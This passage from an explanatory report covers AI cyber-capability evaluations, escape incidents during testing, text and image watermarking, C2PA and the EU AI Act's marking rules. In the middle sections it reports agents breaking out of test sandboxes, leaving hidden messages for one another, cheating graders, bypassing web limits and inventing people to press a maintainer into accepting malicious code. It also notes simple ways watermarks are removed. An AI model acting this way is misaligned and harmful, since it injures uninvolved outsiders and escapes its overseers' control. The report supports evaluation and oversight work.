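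These tasks test single skills, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first exploration to full control of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, not on the industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, which AISI received later, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

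These ranges were easy targets in some respects. The model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

By December, AISI had a partial answer. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*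 (2026).

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error had given the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of defenders may matter a good deal. In separate tests, reported in the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

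The success rates are rough because there were so few attempts. The last column below gives the range of true success rates that fit each result, calculated with the standard exact method at 95% confidence.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
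| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The results in the first two rows overlap too much to prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better, although its success on Cooling Tower makes that likely. The jump on Zero Energy is too large to be explained by chance, since even a model with a 50% success rate would have had only about one chance in 4,000 of succeeding in all 12 runs.

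AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, after its release. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, TechInformed reported. K3 achieved a complete attack on none of 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20. NIST calls the results preliminary and notes that the American closed-weight models ran without their system-level safeguards, so the gap reflects ability and may be smaller or absent between publicly available products. Such an assessment helps defenders judge how urgently to prepare, but this one came too late to affect the decision to publish K3's weights.

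### What a clean result is worth

Suppose evaluators run a model *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to a model with 100 million uses a day.

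| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the 0.1% bound, or zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure cannot establish that. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound only to about 0.16%. Whether a 0.1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be tolerable for rude answers but intolerable for working instructions to attack a hospital.

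The calculation also assumes that use after release resembles the test, but often it doesn't. Customers bring tasks that no evaluator thought of. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, so its pre-release audits gave no warning of the Mythos 5 incident. Attackers search for failures deliberately, and a one-in-a-million failure can become routine once one of them shares how to trigger it. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are, because similar prompts tend to fail together. A thousand slight variations on one question may give little more information than a few dozen different questions.

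OpenAI made a similar point about its own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Monitoring later use can cover more runs than any pre-release test can, but it finds incidents only after they have happened. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The company found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These figures don't give a failure rate, since most of the runs probably offered no chance to reach outside systems, but they show how large a search may have to be to find rare events.

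### Why a careful test can still miss a danger

One reason is time, since some problems take much longer to notice than the 30 days the June order allows. Anthropic's fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, and the company identified it in August. Evaluators can run many trials in parallel, but people still have to design them and interpret unexpected results. Evaluators could gain time by testing early versions during training and continuing after release, as CAISI's agreements allow. This works better for a model behind an API than for an open-weight one.

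Evaluators may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. AISI limited each run on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview's results were still rising at that limit. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under that cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed.

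Different evaluators can also get different results. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's investigation found that the model could take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The targets may not have been equally difficult, but a government's view of the model would have depended on which evaluator it relied on. The sensible response is to treat a capability score as a minimum, use more than one team and publish how the score rises with spending. If the score is still rising at the highest spending tested, an attacker with a larger budget will probably do better.

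Models can sometimes recognise a test. They may then behave better than usual because they expect to be graded, or more recklessly because they assume their actions have no real consequences. Anthropic saw the second effect when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for real networks. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's chain of thought and activations, and compare test results with its conduct in ordinary use. Neither method is conclusive, because models don't write down everything that affects what they do.

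A model can become more capable after testing if someone gives it better tools. AISI runs its shorter tasks with a simple scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task) and acknowledges that a stronger one would raise the scores. A company that builds an agent on the model may supply such a scaffold months after the test. Evaluators can allow for this by using the best tools available and assuming some further improvement, though they have to guess how much. Retesting after a major new tool appears is more reliable, but many tools are private, so evaluators may not know about them.

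The model can also change. The two sets of Mythos Preview results came from different versions under the same name, and AISI warns that later versions of a model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates without any new release. A test report should therefore identify the exact version, and an agreement can require a fresh test after any substantial change. "Substantial" is hard to define because developers update their models often, and fully evaluating every small revision would overwhelm a government team.

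Evaluators are also running out of sufficiently hard tests. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap, so those tasks could no longer measure the limits of its ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI has responded with harder ranges and plans to add active defenders, but at that pace a range that can distinguish between this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

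### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had left its production classifiers off to estimate the models' maximum ability, and that the test environment was not supposed to allow general internet access.

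The models got out anyway, by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also found a way to leave messages for one another, which they used to share discoveries and divide up work. Some searched outside services for solutions to their tasks. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

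The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the further intrusion gained them nothing. A few agents refused to take part, and some objected that the activity was outside their task.

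OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not learn how significant this was. The company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected its tests to the attack only on July 20. Customers' data at OpenAI was unaffected, but Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the tests, had to repair its systems.

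Agents can also exceed the limits of tests run by governments. On July 28, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The activity had begun three days before AISI discovered it, and AISI contained it within about an hour of the discovery.

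This incident also shows how easily a small test can miss such conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of its 35 runs. If that was its true rate, an evaluator who ran it 10 times, as AISI had done with Mythos Preview on each range, would have missed this conduct about three times in four. The 3/*n* calculation is also valid only if the runs are independent. These were not, because GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026).

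On October 9, Anthropic disclosed less dramatic cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites were run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data behind a restriction and got around limits on its own web access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than its earlier incidents. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall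 someone who matched the description. Such a tip takes little effort to send, but it could waste the time of an investigator who took it seriously.

The organisations affected in these cases were not the developer's customers, and most did not know that a test was taking place. Evaluators create this risk when they combine a capable model, weak safeguards and a route to the internet. A useful capability test often requires a capable model with weak safeguards, so the companies and AISI have concentrated on restricting internet access and watching the model while it works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has built that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for internal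 evaluations. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models can use tools in tests, and expects staff to pause a run if they can't explain a severe alert within 30 minutes. AISI will require a specific reason for allowing internet access and will check that a task has a legitimate solution.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, because evaluators can't see how a model treats real websites if it can't reach any. As a compromise, before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI used language models to simulate the whole test environment, then gave Astra a cyber exercise and watched for attacks outside the exercise's scope. Astra attempted them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*,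 describes it creating fake identities and adding malicious code to simulated software projects, much as the agent had done in July. The simulation meant that no real maintainer was deceived, but the 29.2% figure measures Astra's behaviour in an environment that other language models generated.

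## How a mark is put into an output and read back

A mark has to go into every output a model generates after release, whereas evaluators test the model only a limited number of times. The mark must be a signal that a program can find later and that doesn't spoil the output. Text is the hardest to mark because a paragraph has far fewer places to hide a signal than a photograph does.

### Steering the choice of words

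A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step it calculates a probability for every token, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and few readers would care which. Suppose these are the only two candidates, and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%.

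To mark the text, the developer makes the random choice of each token depend on a secret key and the few tokens before it. The choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the tokens agree with it more often than they would by chance. The model itself stays the same, because the key only affects how the software picks from the model's probabilities.

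This method works only when the software picks tokens at random. Developers can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most likely token every time. The key then has no effect, as Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. The key also has no effect, at any temperature, when only one word fits. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model has to write "Mathematica".

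### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest scheme. Before each new token, the software runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number. That number determines which tokens go on a "green list" and which on a "red list". In the strict version, the software never picks a red token. This leaves a very strong mark but can ruin the text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else.

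A softer version favours green tokens by adding a constant, δ, to their raw scores before the software converts the scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, this multiplies a green token's weight relative to red tokens by about 7.4. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 60% to 92%. But if a red word starts at 99% and its green alternative at 1%, the alternative rises only to about 7%. The rule therefore affects word choice much more when the model is undecided than when a single word is clearly right.

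The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens, *g*, among the total, *T*. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, unmarked text should contain about γ*T* green tokens by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

If the green list holds half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and 65% of the tokens in a 200-token text are green, the number of green tokens, *g*, is 130 against an expected 100. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z ≈ 4.2. This text counts as marked because z is above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

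At 50 tokens, the same 65% gives only z ≈ 2.1. About one unmarked text in 60 would score that high by chance, so a detector that accepted such a score would flag far too many unmarked texts. With γ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to z = 2(*s* − 0.5)√*T*, where *s* is the green share. If the excess over 50% falls to a third, the detector therefore needs nine times as much text to reach the same z.

| Green tokens | Tokens needed to reach z = 4 |
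|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their scheme by having OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, continue news articles for 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of about 500 texts. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, meaning that the model had been nearly certain of each next word, often because it was reproducing memorised human writing. The detector caught all of the three-quarters of texts with the highest entropy.

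The stated false positive rate depends on the tokens being independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article about Barack Obama gains another green token every time the name appears. Counting each repeated phrase only once corrects for this.

### Aaronson's proposal

The green list has a drawback even when it works, because it changes the model's probabilities. Two months before that paper appeared, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, publicly proposed a watermark that avoids this problem, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Later schemes, including Google's, share his basic idea.

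Aaronson gave the exact rule in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. A keyed function gives each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1, based on that token and the few before it. The software then picks the token with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.9. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and "grey" scores 0.9^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.77, so the software writes "grey".

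Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" is still chosen exactly 60% of the time. This is because the token with the highest *r*^(1/*p*) is also the one with the lowest −ln(*r*)/*p*, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate *p*. The chance that one such event comes first is its rate divided by the total rate. The probabilities add up to 1, so that chance is *p*.

To read the mark, the detector recalculates *r* for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages 1.5 where the model was choosing between two equally likely words, but stays at 1 where it had no choice. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token, so halving the entropy requires about four times as much text. Lowering the detector's error rate requires much less extra text, because the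 length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the maximum error rate allowed.

OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it worried that customers would dislike the idea and move to a competitor, according to Aaronson in *Theory and AI Alignment*. The scheme always makes the same choice for a given prompt and key, as *MirrorMark* (2026) notes, so a user who asks for a second version of a poem could get the first one again. Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random choices, though this would weaken the mark.

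### SynthID-Text, step by step

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published Google DeepMind's scheme, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic has adopted a version for Claude. The software goes through these steps for every token:

1. It hashes the secret key together with the previous four tokens to get a seed.
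2. From the seed, it gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher score for that round wins its match, and a coin toss settles a tie.
4. The winners meet in the next round, where the scores are different, until one candidate remains. That candidate becomes the next token.

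A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates. Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the effect of each round without drawing them all. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round, which changes a word's probability from *p* to *p*(1 + *g* − *r*), where *g* is now the word's score and *r* is the total probability of all words that score 1. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, then *r* is 0.6, and the probability of "overcast" rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × (1 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.84.

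One round can leave only a limited amount of evidence. A single candidate has a 50% chance of scoring 1. If a match is between two different words with independent scores, the chance that at least one scores 1 is 75%, and that one wins. But if both candidates are the same word, the match offers no choice and the chance stays at 50%. Since the probability of drawing the same word twice is Σ*p*², the expected score in the first round is:

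3/4 − (1/4)Σ*p*²

For the weather sentence, Σ*p*² is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the expected score is 0.62. For the Newton sentence, the expected score is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. Proofreading similarly leaves little of the mark, because a person wrote nearly all the words. Code also tends to carry less of a mark than prose, though comments allow more freedom in wording.

To detect a mark, the software recalculates each token's scores and averages them. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, it averages 6,000 zeros and ones. If these are independent, the average for unmarked text will usually fall between 0.487 and 0.513, compared with about 0.43 to 0.57 for a single round. More rounds make a small excess of ones easier to see, but the benefit eventually runs out because each round uses up some of the model's uncertainty, leaving less for the next.

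A detector can do better than a plain average by giving the early rounds more weight. Google's experiments mainly used a Bayesian detector, which learns from examples of marked and unmarked text and estimates the probability that a new text carries the mark. This improves detection on familiar material, but *TextSeal* (2026) reports that the Bayesian detector's performance fell sharply on text unlike its training examples. A provider with many models and languages would have to keep retraining it, which favors the weighted average for a general-purpose checker.

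In Google's comparison, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's method in text of the same length, especially at low entropy, when a few candidates hold most of the probability for the next word. However, Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy. Text from better models may therefore need to be longer for the mark to be readable.

### What "non-distorting" means

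Google describes its standard version of SynthID-Text as non-distortionary. In the weakest sense, this means that each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible seeds. The table shows how this differs from the green list, giving the probability of "overcast" in the weather sentence under each scheme, with δ = 2 for the green list and one tournament round for SynthID-Text.

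| Which words the key favours | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Only "overcast" | 92% | 84% |
| Only "grey" | 17% | 36% |
| Both or neither | 60% | 60% |
| Average over all keys | 57% | 60% |

The important difference is in the last row, where the green list slightly reduces the overall use of the more likely word and SynthID-Text leaves it unchanged. But the green list leaves a stronger signal in this example, with the chosen word green about 69% of the time, against a 62% chance of a favourable score in one tournament round. SynthID-Text's mark also becomes stronger with more than two candidates in each match, but the probabilities then no longer average out to their original values.

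If the same four tokens appear twice in a response, they produce the same seed both times. The key then pushes the choice of next word in the same direction, and the text can get stuck in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by leaving a token unmarked when the four tokens before it have already appeared together in the response. It can also check against earlier responses, but Google's standard setting doesn't, so different responses come out somewhat more alike.

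Google tested the effect of marking on users by sending a random fraction of live Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the marked model and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers that a smaller Google model, Gemma 7B-IT, gave to 3,000 questions. They had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

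These results are strong evidence about the quality of individual answers, particularly because the live trial covered whatever people happened to ask. They are weaker evidence about variety, because someone who rates one answer can't tell whether many other people received a similar one. The tournament adds little computing time. On Gemma 7B-IT, it raised the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

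### Images, audio and video

A photograph has millions of pixels, and people don't notice tiny changes in most of them. In the simplest image watermark, a key assigns a plus or a minus to every pixel, and the software makes the plus pixels slightly brighter and the minus pixels slightly darker. To read the mark, a detector subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, reverses the sign of the result at the minus pixels and takes the mean.

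Suppose an image has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Without a mark, the pluses and minuses almost cancel, and the mean will usually lie within about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05 of zero. If the software has moved every pixel by one level, the mean will be close to 1, or 20 standard deviations from zero. The square root plays the same role as in the green-list test, but a million pixels provide far more evidence than 200 tokens.

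This simple mark is easy to damage. Cropping or resizing the picture shifts the pixels, so they no longer line up with the key's pluses and minuses. Compression can also damage the mark, because formats such as JPEG save space by discarding faint detail that people can't see, which is where an invisible mark tends to be. In 2022, Aaronson thought pixel-level marks were too easy to remove. He hoped to mark images from OpenAI's DALL-E at the level of their concepts instead, but didn't know whether it would work.

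Developers now commonly train two neural networks together. One adds a faint pattern to the image, and the other tries to recover it after the training software has cropped, compressed or blurred the result. The first network learns to put the pattern where it will survive, while a penalty for visible changes keeps it faint. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture. With these, the developer can instead hide a keyed pattern in the starting noise, and the detector runs the process approximately in reverse to look for it.

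Audio watermarking works similarly. The software makes small changes to the sound, often at frequencies where a louder sound masks them, and the detector looks for the pattern across many short slices of the recording. For video, developers can mark every frame and spread the signal over time, so that a short clip still carries enough of it to detect. The detector can combine evidence from many frames, even if heavy compression has removed detail from each one.

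Watermarks in media often also carry a short message. A 32-bit message, for example, can encode about 4 billion different serial numbers. The text schemes described above give only a yes-or-no signal, although *MirrorMark* proposes a way to put several bits into text. Reading a message requires more evidence than detecting a mark, because the detector has to read every bit correctly.

### Signed metadata and C2PA

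The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for attaching signed records to files. Its public name for these records is Content Credentials. Cameras and editing programs can use the same format, so it covers real photographs as well as generated images.

When an AI service generates an image, its software first writes a set of statements, which the C2PA standard calls assertions. At least one must describe an action, such as creating the file or opening it for editing. For AI-generated media, the standard also requires a field that identifies the type of source. Another assertion contains a cryptographic hash of the file's content, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The hash leaves out the space reserved for the record that holds these assertions, because the record can't contain a hash of itself.

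The software then writes a "claim", which lists each assertion and its hash. It signs the claim with a private key that belongs to the AI company or another signer. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the software usually stores inside the image file.

A verifier first checks that the signature matches the claim and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list. A trusted time-stamp can show that the certificate was valid when the claim was signed, so the record can still be checked after the certificate expires. The verifier then recalculates the hash of each assertion and compares the content hash with the file.

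Any change to the record must therefore pass several checks. If a forger changes "generated by AI" to "taken with a camera", the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If the forger corrects the hash, the signature is no longer valid. To make a new signature that a verifier accepts, the forger needs a private key with a trusted certificate. Deleting the whole record is much easier, and a file without one looks the same as the many files that never had one.

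A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed this record for this exact file, not that the record's statements are true. Under the standard, the signer vouches only for the assertions it marks as its own. If a photo's ordinary metadata includes a GPS location, the content hash can protect that location from later changes, but the signer vouches for the location only if it repeats it in one of its own assertions. A camera could also give a valid credential to a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

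If someone edits the image in software that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier one, so a viewer can follow the file's history. Software without that support may drop the record or leave it with a hash that no longer matches the image. The standard also lets people redact some assertions, for instance to protect a photographer's privacy, but the new claim must disclose the redaction.

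A chat reply is plain text rather than a file, and Goedecke argues that such text can't be signed because there is nothing to attach the signature to. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added support for plain text documents, storing the manifest in the text as a run of invisible Unicode characters. This answers the objection in principle, but any program that strips unusual characters will delete the manifest. Goedecke also describes a cruder method, in which a provider replaces some ordinary spaces with different characters that look the same, but a simple find-and-replace removes them.

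### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also recognise its outputs by their fingerprints, without adding anything to them. A fingerprint is a compact description calculated from the content, such as the broad pattern of light and dark in an image. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The provider stores the fingerprints of its outputs in a database and compares new files with them. Two different pictures can occasionally have similar fingerprints, so C2PA lets people use a fingerprint to find a file's lost record but not to prove that the record belongs to that file.

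With logging, the provider keeps its outputs and searches them for a match to a given text. This works even for an answer too short or predictable to carry a watermark. But a match with predictable text is weak evidence that it came from the provider's model, because many people and programs could produce the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

Logging also creates a privacy problem. Even if the provider answers only yes or no, an employer could paste in a sentence from a confidential document and learn whether someone had used the service to write it. Storing only hashes of the outputs, as websites do with passwords, doesn't easily solve this, because students and journalists copy a paragraph or change a few words, and the altered text has a completely different hash. The provider therefore has to search for shared fragments, and each match reveals more about what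 other users wrote. Aaronson told AXRP that he nevertheless favoured keeping logs for serious cases such as criminal investigations.

### Comparing the techniques

Text watermarks and signed metadata differ most in who can check them. Providers normally use the same secret key to insert and detect a text watermark, so anyone who has the key could forge the mark and make a human's words look like a model's. In 2023, Aaronson said he didn't know how to build a watermark that anyone could read but only the provider could insert. C2PA records use digital signatures, which anyone with the right software can check but only the signer can create.

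A provider can keep its watermark key secret and run a detector for other people. If everyone can use the detector freely, though, someone can keep rewording a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a text detector for approved organisations and a free public checker for signed files.

| Technique | What a match supports | Who can read it | Ordinary handling that can destroy it |
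|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The model probably chose many of the words | Holders of the key and people they give access to | Heavy rewriting, translation with another tool, quoting only a sentence or two |
| Image, audio or video watermark | A tool with the key probably generated or processed the file | Usually holders of the key and people they give access to | Severe cropping, compression or re-recording, depending on the design |
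| Signed metadata | The signer made these statements about this exact file | Anyone with compatible software | Screenshots, format conversion, saving in software that drops the record |
| Fingerprint | The content closely resembles an item in the database | The database's operator and people it gives access to | Large edits or crops |
| Log | The service once produced the same or very similar content | The provider | Heavy rewriting, or routine deletion of old logs |

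Even a reliable match doesn't prove who wrote something. If a person writes an essay in French and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the ideas and structure are the person's. If the person uses Claude only to correct the spelling, there may be no readable mark. A missing mark is even weaker evidence, because the text could be human-written, too short, heavily edited or generated by a model with a different key.

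Developers can combine the techniques to cover some of these gaps. A newspaper's picture editor who receives a screenshot of an AI-generated image won't find the original signed record in it. If the image also has a watermark with a serial number, the editor's software may be able to read the number and fetch a copy of the record from an online repository. The screenshot won't match the hash in that record, so the editor still has to compare the screenshot with the original to see what has changed.

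## The laws that require marking and how companies comply

Until August 2, 2026, companies in Europe and the United States mostly decided for themselves whether to mark what their models generated. Several large companies marked images, but only Google had a text watermark in production in the first half of 2026, according to the blogger mvidmar. On August 2, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers text as well as media, began to apply.

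### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or altered. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers may also consider the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

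Providers don't have to mark outputs if a system only helps with standard editing, as a spelling checker does, or doesn't substantially change the user's material or its meaning. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes.

Deployers have a separate duty to tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. If the deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, they can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper that edits an AI-drafted article doesn't have to label it, but a website that automatically publishes AI-written election reports must label them.

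The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour as a joke has no duty to label it under Article 50, so the provider's hidden mark may be the only sign of where it came from.

The marking duty covers foreign companies if they put a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. It also covers free and open-source systems, although the Act exempts them from many of its other rules. But the duty applies to AI systems, and a developer that publishes only weights is arguably supplying a model, not a system. The duty would then fall on whoever turns the weights into a product.

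### Dates and fines

Systems that reached the EU market on or after August 2, 2026 had to mark their outputs from the start. Providers of older systems had until December 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplified parts of the AI Act, gave them the extra four months. The European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in its Official Journal on July 24, nine days before the original deadline. According to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, nobody has to label content they published before the rules applied.

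The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, and to firms slightly above that size. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

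### Two layers for media, one for text

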